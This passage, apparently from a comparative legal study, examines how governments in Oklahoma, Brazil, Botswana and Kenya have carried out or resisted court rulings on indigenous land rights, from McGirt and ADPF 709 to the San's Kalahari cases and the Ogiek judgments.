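*McGirt* was a criminal case, and Justice Gorsuch stressed that the Court was deciding only what "Indian country" meant under the Major Crimes Act. Oklahoma has relied on that limit to keep its power in other areas.

Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who lived on the reservation and worked for the nation, asked for an exemption from state income tax. Her claim had support in a 1973 US Supreme Court ruling that Arizona could not tax what a Navajo woman earned on her own reservation. The Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled against Stroble in 2025, holding that it should not extend *McGirt* to taxes unless the US Supreme Court did so first. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, which left the tax in place without endorsing the state court's reasoning. For now, the reservation's status limits Oklahoma's power to prosecute Stroble for serious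 crimes but not its power to tax her income.

The nations have done better so far over hunting and fishing. In June 2026 a judge let them proceed with suits against state licence requirements for tribal citizens on reservation land, finding that they had "colorable claims" (plausible ones), according to Law360's *Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says*. Stitt will not be governor when those suits finish. *Tainted Gov* (Williamson, 2026) notes that Oklahoma elected Mike Mazzei to succeed him.

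Congress has not abolished the reservations. In 2021 Tom Cole, an Oklahoma congressman and Chickasaw citizen, introduced a bill that would have let the Chickasaw and Cherokee nations negotiate with the state over criminal jurisdiction. Other nations opposed it, and it did not pass.

A 2005 transport act lets Oklahoma ask to run federal environmental programmes on Indian land, and Stitt made that request within weeks of the *McGirt* ruling. The Trump administration decided in the state's favour and the Pawnee Nation sued, but a federal court upheld the decision two to one in October 2026. Oklahoma may enforce its pollution rules on tribal land without consulting the tribes, according to KTOK's *Judges Uphold Trump Rollback Of Tribal Consultation Rules* (2026).

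## Brazil: the same court orders under two governments

Between 2020 and 2022, Brazil's highest court, the Supreme Federal Court, repeatedly ordered President Jair Bolsonaro's government to protect indigenous peoples from illegal miners, but the mining spread. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president in January 2023. Within weeks, police, soldiers and environmental inspectors began moving into the worst-affected territory, and by mid-2026 very little mining was left there. Because the lawsuit and the judge in charge of it stayed the same, the change of president offers something close to a controlled comparison between an unwilling executive and a willing one. The comparison is imperfect because the court's orders also grew stronger, and money and public attention changed too.

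### Who protects indigenous land

According to the national council on indigenous policy (CNPI 2025), Article 231 of the 1988 constitution recognises indigenous peoples' "original" right to the lands they traditionally occupy and requires the state to demarcate and protect those lands. The right is called original because it is older than any government decision, and demarcation only records it.

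The federal executive is responsible for demarcating indigenous land. Funai, the indigenous affairs agency, studies the land and proposes boundaries, the justice minister approves them, and the president ratifies them by decree. The executive also commands nearly everyone who could keep intruders out, including the Federal Police, the armed forces, Funai's own staff and Ibama, the environmental agency. A transitional clause in the 1988 constitution gave the executive five years to finish demarcating, but it still has not done so.

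The largest of these territories, on the border with Venezuela, belongs to the Yanomami and the Ye'kwana. It is about the size of Portugal, and some parts can be reached only by air. Miners (*garimpeiros*) go there for gold and cassiterite, a tin ore. They bring malaria and contaminate the rivers with the mercury they use to extract gold.

### What the Court ordered

In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the national indigenous federation APIB and six political parties, including Lula's Workers' Party, filed ADPF 709. An ADPF is a case filed directly with the Supreme Federal Court, alleging that public authorities are violating a basic principle of the constitution. Under older precedents, the only associations that could file one were those whose members shared a trade or profession. Justice Luís Roberto Barroso, who oversaw the case, set those precedents aside so that APIB could sue in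 its own name.

APIB asked the Court to have invaders removed, by the armed forces if necessary, from seven territories: Yanomami, Karipuna, Uru-Eu-Wau-Wau, Kayapó, Araribóia, Munduruku and Trincheira Bacajá. Barroso (2020), in *Medida Cautelar na Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 709*, called removal "imperative and indispensable" but declined to order it for the time being. He wrote that some requests could not be met "by a simple act of will, pen and ink". He reasoned that removing tens of thousands of people could set off fighting, and that the police and soldiers sent to do it might carry the virus into the villages.

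Barroso instead ordered the government to isolate the invaders from the villages. It also had to set up health barriers around isolated peoples, create a crisis room with indigenous members, extend indigenous health care to lands that the president had not yet ratified, and write a proper Covid plan. The full court upheld the order in August 2020. According to Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, Barroso gave the government 60 days to present a plan for removing the invaders. In a petition the following May, APIB (2021) quoted his promises to press for removal and asked him to keep them.

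Barroso responded on 24 May 2021 with a much stronger order. It told the government to take "all necessary measures" immediately to protect the life, health and safety of the Yanomami and the Munduruku, send as many people as needed, and keep them there as long as the danger lasted. The full court upheld the order unanimously in June, as IHU (2021), a Jesuit university institute, reported.

### What the Bolsonaro government did

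The government never announced it would disobey. Its lawyers told the Court in 2020 that the government had already suspended outsiders' access to the lands of isolated peoples and was running police and military operations against invaders. They also argued that resources were limited, that the agencies knew more about the problem than judges did, and that judicial interference could disrupt policies under way.

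In his June 2021 vote, Barroso (2021) found that the government had at least partly complied with the orders on the health barriers and the crisis room. On the other measures, he complained of a lack of transparency and "delaying acts of every kind". He added that many officials had done their best, but that enough others had failed to do so to put the indigenous peoples at risk. The Federal Police had drawn up a secret plan for the seven territories, with a first operation due in late April 2021. Barroso learned of a clash between miners and Yanomami at the village of Palimiu from the press, because he had no official information.

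Parts of the May order seem designed to get around reluctant superiors. Inspectors could destroy mining equipment where they found it without their superiors' permission, and the Federal Police had to tell every participating officer about this power. Barroso also forbade the government to publicise its operations or their dates, which would have given miners time to hide. But the vote set no fine for disobedience and named no official who would be held responsible for it.

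Barroso later blocked Funai's decision to stop protecting unratified lands. He said the decision signalled to invaders that the government would leave them alone, Brasil de Fato reported.

Mining in the Yanomami territory kept growing. In August 2026, Ibama presented the Senate with yearly counts of new mining areas detected there.

| Year | President | New mining alerts | Area (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
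| 2020 | Bolsonaro | 627 | 125 |
| 2021 | Bolsonaro | 2,344 | 922 |
| 2022 | Bolsonaro | 2,497 | 1,234 |
| 2023 | Lula | 659 | 285 |
| 2024 | Lula | 284 | 111 |
| 2025 | Lula | 119 | 43 |
| 2026 (part of the year) | Lula | 23 | 12 |

In 2022, the first full year after the stronger order, the area under new alerts was a third larger than in 2021. At least 570 indigenous children in the territory died of preventable causes during Bolsonaro's presidency, according to Brasil de Fato.

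The government's conduct fell somewhere between defiance and narrow compliance, as those terms are used for the other cases. It wrote plans, set up barriers and held meetings, which a judge could check from Brasília, but the miners stayed where they were.

### The operations from 2023

In January 2023 Lula's government declared a public health emergency in the Yanomami territory, and at the end of the month Barroso explicitly ordered the removal of the miners. Federal forces concentrated on cutting off supplies, because a mine in the forest cannot run for long without fuel and food from outside. They blocked the two main rivers, the Uraricoera and the Mucajaí, and targeted aircraft, airstrips and fuel dealers. By July 2026 Ibama had demolished 41 airstrips inside the territory. It also fined sellers for irregular trade in 1.56 million litres of aviation fuel.

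New mining fell by more than three-quarters in the first year, but some miners stayed. Alerts detect newly opened ground, so they can fall while people keep digging in old pits. The total mined area grew by 7% in 2023, to more than 5,000 hectares, according to a television report cited by Brasil de Fato. A widely quoted estimate puts the number of miners at about 20,000 when Lula took office, and IHU (2024) reported that about 7,000 remained in April 2024.

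Miners had started to return once the first wave of operations eased. IHU blamed the government's setbacks partly on poor cooperation from the armed forces. Lula was willing to carry out the order, but some of the people he needed to enforce it were apparently less willing.

In early 2024 the government launched new operations against the returning miners, and in March it opened a permanent office, the Casa de Governo, to coordinate the agencies in Roraima, the state where most of the mining was. The area under alerts in the first half of 2024 was 75% smaller than a year earlier, according to a July report from IHU. By 7 July 2026 the agencies had carried out 10,930 actions, by the office's own count in *Operação de Desintrusão da Terra Indígena Yanomami*. In the first five months of 2026 the air force also intercepted 61 aircraft and fired one warning shot.

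The office says that active mining fell from 4,570 hectares in March 2024 to 4.4 hectares in July 2026, a drop of 99.9%. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the starting figure is not far below the total area miners had ever dug up and so may include abandoned pits. It also dates from Lula's second year, so it cannot be used to compare him with Bolsonaro. Ibama's yearly alerts are better for that comparison, and they fell by 97% between 2022 and 2025.

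Health also improved. The health ministry reported that malaria deaths fell by 80.8% between January 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *Malaria deaths in Yanomami territory fall 80% in 2025, government says* (2026). Deaths from malnutrition were 68% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. Removing miners was only part of the reason, since the government also sent medical teams and more than 114,000 food parcels.

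The miners' guns remained. Borges (2026), in *Garimpo inunda terra Yanomami com armas e causa mortes*, reported that 30 Yanomami with gunshot wounds reached the main hospital in Boa Vista, Roraima's capital, between January and August 2026, mostly from the areas where mining had been worst. Nobody had compiled such figures before, so it is impossible to say whether shootings were rising or falling.

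### Other territories

The government also removed settlers and other non-indigenous occupiers from Apyterewa and Trincheira Bacajá, in the state of Pará. The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 709* records that Barroso had approved the plan for both, then had to address a separate decision from his own court that seemed to contradict it. He later praised the removals but wanted safeguards against the occupiers' return. He also ordered the government to write rules for Funai's police powers, including which of its staff could carry weapons. Brasil de Fato reported that Funai was still not exercising those powers, so its staff could not seize or destroy intruders' equipment.

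Greenpeace found that some mining moved from one indigenous territory to another in 2023 and 2024, and that the total did not fall, according to Brasil de Fato. In Sararé, in Mato Grosso, the mined area grew by 93% in a year, to 1,816 hectares. Sararé was not one of the seven territories in APIB's suit, so although the government had a constitutional duty to protect it, no judge was asking for monthly results there.

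### Could something else explain the change?

The price of gold is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. Gold cost roughly $1,900 an ounce when Lula took office and well over $4,000 by late 2026, which should have drawn more miners into the forest. The growth of mining in Sararé, where nobody was stopping the miners, suggests that it did.

Publicity is harder to dismiss as a reason the government acted in 2023. That January, photographs of starving Yanomami children shocked Brazil, and Lula flew to Roraima. Any president would have been under pressure to act. But the crisis was already known. In May 2021 a public health association had warned that the situation resembled the gold rush that began in 1987, when by some accounts 15 to 20% of the Yanomami died. Barroso quoted the warning in his vote, and Bolsonaro's government still did not clear out the miners. Lula's visit also created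 part of the publicity.

Money mattered. Ibama committed R$140,000 in Roraima in 2020, the year of the first order and its lowest figure since at least 2016. In 2024 it committed R$2.3 million. These sums leave out costs that Ibama's headquarters pays centrally, but they show a clear increase. In 2023 Lula also created a separate budget line for Ibama's work under ADPF 709, and the agency committed R$113 million from it in two years, mostly for transport and field operations. That line has provided no money since the end of 2024. New mining still kept falling, perhaps because other agencies were doing more of the work by then.

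Still, the money and the new office in Roraima are hardly rival explanations, because a government that wanted to obey the Court would have had to provide both.

A more serious complication is that the orders changed. In 2020 Barroso refused to order removal, so the Court had not yet required part of what Bolsonaro did not do. But the order of May 2021, issued 19 months before Bolsonaro left office, was broad enough to cover most of what Lula's government later did, including a force that would stay while the danger lasted. Accounts also differ on timing, since Greenpeace dates the tougher inspections in the Yanomami territory from 2022, the year before Lula took office. Ibama recorded its highest number of alerts that year, so any earlier effort had little effect.

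The most likely explanation is therefore that the new executive wanted the miners out. One change of government is weak evidence by itself, though a new president also made a difference in Botswana.

### Raposa Serra do Sol

An older case in Roraima also depended on federal enforcement. Lula ratified the demarcation of Raposa Serra do Sol, a territory of the Macuxi and other peoples, in 2005, during his first presidency. A handful of large rice growers refused to leave. The federal government sent police to remove them in 2008, but the Supreme Federal Court stopped the operation while it considered whether the demarcation was valid. In March 2009 the Court upheld the demarcation and gave the growers until the end of April to leave. They left, with federal police present to make sure they did.

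In this case, the executive had been trying to remove the growers before the Court ruled. The judgment settled the legal dispute and let the police continue, so it required the president to do only what he already wanted. The case is therefore a poor test of whether a Brazilian court can make an unwilling government act.

The ruling also hurt other peoples. Teles Júnior and Fernandez Osco (2024) recount in *O julgamento do Marco Temporal das terras indígenas pelo Supremo Tribunal Federal* that the judges recognised the peoples' right to Raposa but used the date of the constitution, 5 October 1988, as a test for recognising other indigenous lands. They also attached a list of conditions. The Court said in 2013 that the decision did not bind judges in other cases (APIB, 2025), but it had given landowners and politicians an argument they could use.

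### The "time frame" dispute

Under the time frame rule (*marco temporal*), an indigenous people can claim only land it held on 5 October 1988 or was already fighting for in court. Supporters say a fixed date protects farmers who bought land in good faith, often with titles the state had issued. Opponents say the rule rewards whoever drove a people off its land before 1988. Many of the displaced peoples could not have gone to court, since the law of the time treated them as wards of the state.

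The Court rejected the rule on 21 September 2023. Within days, Congress passed a bill to write the rule into law. Lula vetoed much of the bill, but Congress overrode him on 14 December, by 321 votes to 137 in the Chamber of Deputies and 53 to 19 in the Senate, according to Band Amazonas.

This was a legislative override, but Brazil's judges, unlike New Zealand's, could use a written constitution to strike it down. In December 2025 the Supreme Federal Court struck the rule down again. It also held that the federal government had violated the constitution by failing to complete demarcation within five years of 1988 (law firm Mayer Brown, *Brazil’s Supreme Court Concludes Ruling on the Indigenous Time Limit Doctrine*, 2026).

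The judges now had to make the executive do what it had put off for more than 30 years. They gave public authorities 180 days to start following a set of transitional instructions, according to a brief by the Catholic indigenous rights group Cimi (2026). Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that the government has ten years to finish all pending demarcations. That deadline falls in the mid-2030s, after two more presidential elections.

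The Court's 2023 ruling also lets owners whose title came from the state claim compensation for the land itself, as well as for buildings and other improvements, and stay until the government has paid the undisputed part. This is fairer to a family that bought its farm from the state, and it may reduce violent resistance. But an indigenous people can now win its case and still have to wait for the government to pay the owners, much as the tribes of Washington State have waited for the state to fix its culverts. A government that disliked a demarcation could delay it just by leaving compensation out of the budget.

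Indigenous organisations contested these terms and others, including looser rules on consulting them, according to Crítica's *STF julga recursos contra partes da decisão que anulou marco temporal* (2026). Justice Gilmar Mendes, who wrote the leading opinion, voted in June 2026 that the decision contained no omission or contradiction to correct. The Court suspended its judgment of the appeals on 14 August when another justice asked for more time, according to Brasil de Fato's *STF suspende julgamento de recursos sobre o Marco Temporal* (2026).

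The Senate has also approved a constitutional amendment on the time frame, which Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Entre avanços e riscos* (2026) lists among the main threats. An amendment would be much harder for the Court to strike down than a statute, though the Court can do so if an amendment abolishes basic rights. Passing one takes three-fifths of each house, or 308 deputies and 49 senators, and the majorities that overrode Lula's veto in 2023 were larger than that. Levi's *Câmara faz ofensiva contra direitos indígenas em meio a julgamento decisivo* (2026), written for Cimi, reports that in June 2026 the Chamber was also advancing a bill against the existing demarcation procedure.

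Some mining on indigenous lands could become legal. In August 2026 the Court provisionally upheld an order that lets indigenous people mine their own lands, according to Jornal de Brasília's *STF mantém autorização para que indígenas possam explorar mineração em suas terras* (2026). It gave Congress 24 months to regulate this mining, according to Brasil de Fato's *STF manda Congresso regulamentar mineração em terra indígena em até dois anos* (2026). Depending on what Congress writes, inspectors may find it harder to tell a lawful mine from an invader's.

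### The election of October 2026

Lula's opponent in the 2026 presidential election was Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son. After the first round on 4 October, Yanomami associations reported that miners were dividing up plots in the territory because they expected Flávio to win. *Yanomami denunciam invasões de garimpeiros perto do 2º turno* (Borges, 2026) describes allegations that miners had telephoned young people in the villages to say they were coming back, and had offered to pay them to clear airstrips. Dário Kopenawa, who heads one of the associations, said that planes carrying miners had begun to fly over the territory.

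The associations plainly did not want Bolsonaro to win, and they made the reports public two days before the runoff. His campaign did not respond to questions. If the reports are accurate, though, they are unusually direct evidence of what the miners feared. The Court's orders would have remained in force whoever won, but the miners were counting on a different president not to carry them out.

Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.78% of the vote (Santos, *Lula Leads Split Brazil, 99.9% Counted*, 2026). Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled, according to PBS News (*Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results*, 2026).

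The operations will probably continue in Lula's new term, since his government built them and takes credit for the results. But Congress will be no friendlier to him, and a swing of less than two percentage points would have elected a president whom the miners expected to ignore the court orders. The miners are also still trying to operate. In early November, Vilanova (2026) reported in *Garimpo ilegal* that federal forces had disabled another 15 airstrips and seized 10 aircraft in three months.

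## Botswana: the San and the Central Kalahari Game Reserve

In December 2006 Botswana's High Court ruled that the government had wrongly removed San people from their homes in the Central Kalahari Game Reserve. The government let the people named in the lawsuit go back, but it would not let them reopen their old borehole, and relatives who had not sued needed permits to join them. This is a fairly clear example of narrow compliance, because the government could cite the text of the ruling for most of what it did.

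### A game reserve with people in it

The San are the hunter-gatherer peoples of southern Africa. Botswana's courts and officials usually call them Basarwa or Bushmen. Britain, which ruled the country until 1966, created the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1961 on 52,000 square kilometres of dry land where San and some of their Bakgalagadi neighbours already lived. The official who had surveyed the San for the colonial government later testified that he had wanted a reserve for people. He proposed a game reserve instead, partly because white farmers nearby would have seen a Bushman reserve as a threat to their supply of labour.

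The new law forbade hunting, but officials ignored the ban. From 1963, the San of the reserve could enter it without a permit. By the 1990s most residents lived in a few small settlements, where they hunted, grew melons and beans, and kept goats. They also depended on the government for trucked water, food rations and a mobile clinic.

In 1986 the government decided to encourage, but not force, the residents to leave the reserve. It gave three main reasons. Its wildlife experts said that people disturbed the wild animals and that livestock could infect them. The government also argued that supplying remote settlements was too expensive to continue indefinitely, and that the residents would be better off near schools, clinics and jobs.

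The government built two villages outside the reserve, New Xade and Kaudwane, and moved most of the reserve's population there in 1997. The Mail & Guardian's *Bushman land comes home* (2006) describes these removals as forced, but the residents' own lawyers eventually accepted that they were not. Most of the people who moved that year stayed in the new villages, and New Xade had a clinic with a maternity ward, which the reserve lacked. Hundreds of others refused to leave the reserve. Officials had promised them that services would continue, and had written in one 1997 letter that this would be so for as long as there was "a human soul" in the reserve.

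In August 2001 the government announced that it would end the services after all, and it did so on 31 January 2002. It then sent 29 large trucks and seven smaller vehicles to settlements with fewer than 700 people in total. Officials dismantled huts, recorded property for compensation, and moved 355 adults and children out. They emptied the water tanks while people were still living there and sealed the borehole at Mothomelo, which had supplied most of the settlements. The wildlife department also stopped issuing hunting licences and cancelled existing ones.

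### What the judges decided

Roy Sesana, a San activist, and 242 others sued in February 2002, during the removals. The trial took about 130 days of hearings and was the longest and most expensive in Botswana up to then. In *Sesana v. Attorney General*, the High Court of Botswana answered seven questions about the removals.

| Question | Answer | Dissenting judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did the applicants lawfully possess the land in their settlements? | Yes | None |
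| Did the government deprive them of it forcibly or wrongly, without their consent? | Yes | Dibotelo |
| Was ending the services unlawful or unconstitutional? | No | Dow |
| Did the government have to restore the services? | No | Dow |
| Was refusing them hunting licences unlawful? | Yes | None |
| Was refusing the licences unconstitutional? | Yes | Dibotelo |
| Was it unlawful and unconstitutional to require permits for them to enter? | Yes | Dibotelo |

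Justice Mpaphi Phumaphi was in the majority on every issue. He did not believe that people who had refused to move for years had suddenly changed their minds when the trucks arrived. Many could not read, and officials had them put thumbprints on blank or half-completed forms without telling them that accepting compensation meant they could not return. Justice Maruping Dibotelo thought they must have understood this, since people who had moved earlier had received compensation on similar terms.

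Phumaphi also held that stopping food rations and hunting at the same time amounted to condemning those who stayed to "death by starvation". That is in tension with the majority's view that the government could lawfully end the rations. The explanation seems to be that the residents had a right to feed themselves but not to receive food from the government.

On conservation, Justice Unity Dow said the experts had explained why a government might want people out of a game reserve, but that this did not make it lawful to remove them. She was also unimpressed by lengthy evidence about how about 600 people might affect wildlife in so large a reserve. The government's own 2000 regulations had allowed for residents and some hunting.

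Sesana told the press that the real reason for the removals was diamonds. His lawyer told the court that this was not part of the case, and the judges found the prospecting site at Gope abandoned when they visited. Gem Diamonds later received mining rights in the reserve, which makes the suspicion easier to understand. But Dow had pointed out that Gope was far from the other settlements, and that moving people from Molapo to Kaudwane brought them closer to Gope.

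### How the government applied the ruling

The applicants first asked the court to restore their land immediately. In 2003, with both sides' consent, the Court of Appeal turned their requests into a list of questions for the High Court, and the final order consisted of that court's answers. The order set no deadline and did not require officials to take anyone home or unseal a borehole, so an official who did neither was not disobeying it.

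The government had also asked the judges to say exactly who would benefit if it lost. Dibotelo agreed that the outcome should bind only the parties and attached a list of the 189 applicants who had authorised lawyers to represent them.

Two days after the ruling, the Mail & Guardian reported that more than 1,000 people could return immediately. The applicants' lawyer, Gordon Bennett, expected them to "work out some kind of arrangement with the government". The Attorney General instead announced that the 189 listed applicants could enter freely with their young children, but everyone else still needed a permit. This split families, since an applicant's brother or grown daughter might not be on the list.

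The government did not resume water deliveries, and the court had said it did not have to. The government also refused to let residents use the Mothomelo borehole. The judges had faulted the wildlife department for cancelling hunting licences without hearing the residents and for following a cabinet policy instead of using its own judgment. Officials could still reject individual applications, though, and residents who hunted without a licence risked arrest. A national ban stopped most hunting from 2014 to 2019.

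According to *Days of Basarwa in CKGR numbered* (Charles, 2022), Botswana also amended its constitution less than a week before the judgment to repeal a clause that supported the San's position, and the judges did not know. Judge Phumaphi quoted that clause, which let the state keep people other than Bushmen out of certain areas for the Bushmen's protection. But he also relied on everyone's freedom of movement, which remained in the constitution, so the repeal removed only part of the basis for his ruling.

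The government was within its rights to withhold services, because the court had ruled by two votes to one that it did not have to provide them. Its decision to limit permit-free entry to the 189 listed applicants is harder to defend. The judges let the applicants enter without permits because the applicants were lawful residents who had never agreed to leave for good, and those reasons applied equally to neighbours who had not joined the lawsuit.

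### The right to a borehole

The refusal to reopen the borehole led to a second case, *Mosetlhanyane v. Attorney General*. This time the residents asked for permission to reopen it at their own expense, and for an assurance that contractors could get permits to enter and do the work (Dinokopila 2011).

The government replied that people who chose to live far from services were to blame for their own lack of water, and denied that it was using thirst to keep them out. It had originally justified the removals partly by the cost of trucking in water, but that cost could not explain why it would not let residents pay for their own. On their tour, the judges in the first case had seen a solar-powered borehole that the government's wildlife department had provided for animals elsewhere in the reserve.

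In January 2011 the Court of Appeal reversed a High Court ruling against the residents. It held that they lawfully occupied their settlement and needed no special water right to draw household water from a borehole. They could reopen the old borehole and sink others. According to JURIST's *Botswana appeals court grants water rights to Bushmen* (2011), the court called the government's treatment of the residents "degrading" and ordered the government to pay their legal costs.

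The judges also rejected the government's reading of the 2006 ruling. According to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, they said the right to live in the reserve was not limited to the 189 applicants, because the applicants had sued for their community as well as for themselves. Officials still kept requiring permits from people who were not on the list. Since the appeal had been about water, officials could treat the highest court's remark about residence as a side issue.

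Drilling began that August, more than nine years after officials sealed the borehole. ESCR-Net's *Mosetlhanyane and others v. Attorney General of Botswana* reports that Gem Diamonds said it would work with a charity to support four boreholes. This part of the ruling was relatively easy to carry out as long as someone else paid, because the government only had to stop refusing.

### The burial of Pitseng Gaoberekwe

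Pitseng Gaoberekwe, a San hunter, lived in the reserve nearly all his life and moved to New Xade in old age to be near a clinic. He died in December 2021. His family wanted to bury him at Metsiamanong, his old settlement, but the wildlife department objected, and the district council sued to have him buried in New Xade.

The High Court ordered Lesiame Pitseng to bury his father, Gaoberekwe, outside the reserve. When he did not comply, a judge found him in contempt in April 2022 and gave him ten days to carry out the burial or spend 30 days in custody, according to Daily News' *No CKGR funeral for Gaoberekwe* (2022). The San had never had a similar order against the officials who kept them out of the reserve.

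In December 2022 the Court of Appeal also ruled against the family. Basimanebotlhe (2022), in *A week to bury anywhere except CKGR*, reports that the judges found no right to a burial in the reserve and noted that the son had never formally challenged the refusal to allow one. They treated Gaoberekwe as a resident of New Xade, which counted against his family, but he had gone there for medical care that the government no longer provided in the reserve. The 2006 ruling had allowed the government to withdraw that care.

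The family still did not bury him. His body remained in a mortuary while they took the case to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights.

Duma Boko became president in November 2024, after an election that removed the party that had governed since independence. His law firm had represented the San in the *Sesana* case, although Dow complained in her judgment that he had spent more effort criticising the court in the press than helping his clients in court. The new justice minister had been the Gaoberekwe family's lawyer, according to The Gazette's *CKGR Corpse Case to Be Withdrawn*. On 10 December, three years after Gaoberekwe's death, Boko attended his burial at Metsiamanong.

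AFP's *Botswana buries indigenous elder after three-year rights dispute* (2024) described the president as overturning court decisions. The government said it had won the case and could choose not to enforce the judgment. High Court rules let a winning party abandon a judgment in its favour. A retired judge agreed with the government, according to The Voice's *Boko is right*.

Mabuse Pule, an MP, raised the issue again in August 2026, when he asked in parliament whether the burial had undermined the courts. Rasaka (2026), in *Gov’t concedes Gaoberekwe burial ruling sets precedent, framing it as restorative justice*, reports that an assistant minister called it "administrative mercy" and admitted that it set a precedent. The legal argument seems sound, because the judges had found that the family had no right to the burial, which left the government free to permit it.

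In Brazil, a new president carried out orders that his predecessor had neglected. Botswana's President Boko went further and gave a San family something the courts had denied them. But such decisions depend on who is in office, and a later president could refuse the next family and cite the same judgments.

### What residents have in 2026

The residents' court victories still give them the right to live in the reserve and to use boreholes they pay for themselves. No court has ruled that they are entitled to a clinic or a school, and they do not hold title to the land.

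A committee of ministries that Boko set up in February 2025 recommended returning land to indigenous communities. The state-run Daily News reported that on 9 November 2026 he announced plans to restore rights over all 52,000 square kilometres of the reserve, which would remain a protected area.

Joseph Mbaiwa, a conservation scholar, opposes the plan. He told The Patriot, a Gaborone newspaper, that it would harm wildlife and tourism, and asked whether anyone had counted how many people want to go back, since many now own livestock elsewhere (allAfrica's *Botswana* (2026) carries the article). He also warned that communities removed from other parks would make the same demand. Kebareeditse Ntshogotho, a San man from Khwai, said his community would ask to return to the Moremi reserve. Mbaiwa's question about numbers is fair, but it concerns what services to plan for. The communities removed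 from other parks may have valid claims.

Khoebee Satau, who chairs a regional indigenous network, welcomed the announcement but said its success would depend on real access to the land, protection from mining and tourism companies, and the return of basic services. The San lost their claim to those services in the original lawsuit.

In late November, a delegation of indigenous leaders took a declaration to the government. The declaration still listed the Central Kalahari among the places they wanted back, and asked for collective land titles and legal recognition of hunting and gathering (Rasaka 2026, *Indigenous leaders press Botswana on recognition and land rights*). Boko asked for patience. He suggested that a proposed Constitutional Court might hear some of their grievances, allAfrica reported.

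## Kenya: the Ogiek and the African Court

In May 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Kenya had violated the rights of the Ogiek, a people whom successive governments had evicted from the Mau Forest. In 2022 the Court ordered the government to compensate them and give them title to their land. By December 2025 Kenya had done neither, and it had not followed the Court's order to publish the judgments.

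The African Court, an African Union body based in Arusha, Tanzania, has no officers in Kenya, so it depends on the government that lost the case to carry out its judgment. Judge Boldt, by contrast, could send federal officers onto Puget Sound, and Brazil's judges could at least give orders to the Federal Police.

### How the case reached Arusha

The Ogiek traditionally hunt, gather wild plants and keep bees in the Mau, East Africa's largest mountain forest and an important source of Kenya's water. They number about 52,000, according to *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority* (Claridge, 2026). Claridge, a lawyer, has advised the Ogiek on the case since 2009 and was their lead counsel for much of it. She writes that governments gave parts of the forest to outsiders, including political allies, and allowed logging and tea plantations there without sharing the proceeds. The Ogiek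 protested for about 60 years and brought many cases in Kenya's courts, without success.

In October 2009 the Kenya Forest Service told the Ogiek and other residents to leave. ESCR-Net's *Ogiek case* and the 2017 judgment both give the deadline as 30 days, but Claridge says it was 14. Three organisations complained to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints and makes recommendations to governments. In November the Commission asked Kenya to suspend the notice. Kenya did not evict the Ogiek on that occasion, but it did not respond to the Commission, which took the case to the Court in July 2012.

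The Ogiek could not have sued in the African Court themselves, because individuals and organisations can sue only a state that has filed a declaration allowing it, and Kenya never has. The Commission was therefore the formal party, and the Ogiek, like the Cherokee in *Worcester*, won a case that somebody else had brought. This harmed the Ogiek less than it did the Cherokee, because the Commission kept pressing the case after it won.

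### The two judgments

According to Africa Legal, the Court found in 2017 that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights to their ancestral land, culture, religion, natural resources, development and freedom from discrimination. The Court rejected a further claim about the right to life.

Kenya had defended the evictions as a way to protect the forest. The Court found no evidence that the Ogiek had destroyed it, according to The Standard's *Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting*. The Kenyan newspaper attributes much of the damage to large-scale logging and politically approved land allocations. The ruling does not forbid every removal for conservation, because a government may still restrict property rights for a genuine public need, but Kenya could hardly justify evicting the Ogiek for damage that its own decisions had largely caused.

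In 2017 the African Court ordered Kenya only to take "all appropriate measures" within a reasonable time and to report back within six months. In June 2022 the Court added a detailed list of orders, while the 2017 order stayed in force. Kenya had to pay KES 57.85 million for material harm and KES 100 million for moral harm, meaning the community's suffering. The Court put these sums at about $445,000 and $770,000, which together come to roughly $23 for each of the 52,000 Ogiek. The money was to go into a community development fund.

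The African Court held that the Ogiek owned the forest land they had long occupied, rejecting Kenya's argument that it needed only to give them access to the forest. It ordered the government to identify that land with the Ogiek, mark its boundaries and give them collective title. Claridge says the deadline for this was two years, but the operative order, as quoted in the Court's *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* (2025), contains no date. Where outsiders held leases, the government had to arrange negotiations between them and the Ogiek. If these failed, it had to compensate the leaseholders and return the land to the Ogiek.

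Kenya also had a year to recognise the Ogiek fully as an indigenous people, and it had to consult them about any project on their land. The Court scheduled a hearing on Kenya's progress, which it had never done before.

### Task forces and evictions

Kenya never announced that it would disobey the Court. It appointed a task force in November 2018, which reported in October 2019. A committee from several ministries had still not finished its own report when the Court heard the parties in 2025.

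The National Land Commission, a Kenyan state body, made the most developed proposal in March 2024. It recommended finding out which Ogiek had never received land from a settlement scheme and settling them on "appropriate land". The Forest Service would consider giving the Ogiek licences to keep bees, gather medicines and worship in the Mau. The Court had ruled that the Ogiek owned land in the forest, but a licence would only give them permission to use it, and the Forest Service could presumably withdraw that permission. In 2025 the executive was still considering the recommendations.

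Kenya told the Court that some Ogiek had received land between 1963 and 2009 and sold it to people who now lived there. Other communities also lived in the Mau, and rival Ogiek groups had made separate claims. Any government would have had to resolve these competing claims before issuing titles. But ten Ogiek communities had already drawn up lists of their members, formed land committees and begun mapping their boundaries, as Kenya's own Community Land Act requires. The judges found that the government could show no comparable progress.

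The evictions continued. In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government evicted about 600 people, Witness Radio reports. In October and November 2023, dozens of armed forest and wildlife guards entered Sasimwani and Nkareta, two Ogiek areas that the judgments covered. According to Claridge, they burned houses and schools and forced out more than 700 people. Her account relies largely on evidence from the Ogiek's side, but she says the government did not rebut it at the hearing. Kenya evidently had people who could enforce a decision about the Mau, and it used them to evict the Ogiek.

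### The hearing and the order of December 2025

The Court first convened the hearing in November 2024. Kenya asked for at least three more months, citing recent changes in its government, and the Court gave it 90 days. Kenya filed its report in May 2025, nearly two years late and about three weeks before the new hearing date of 4 June.

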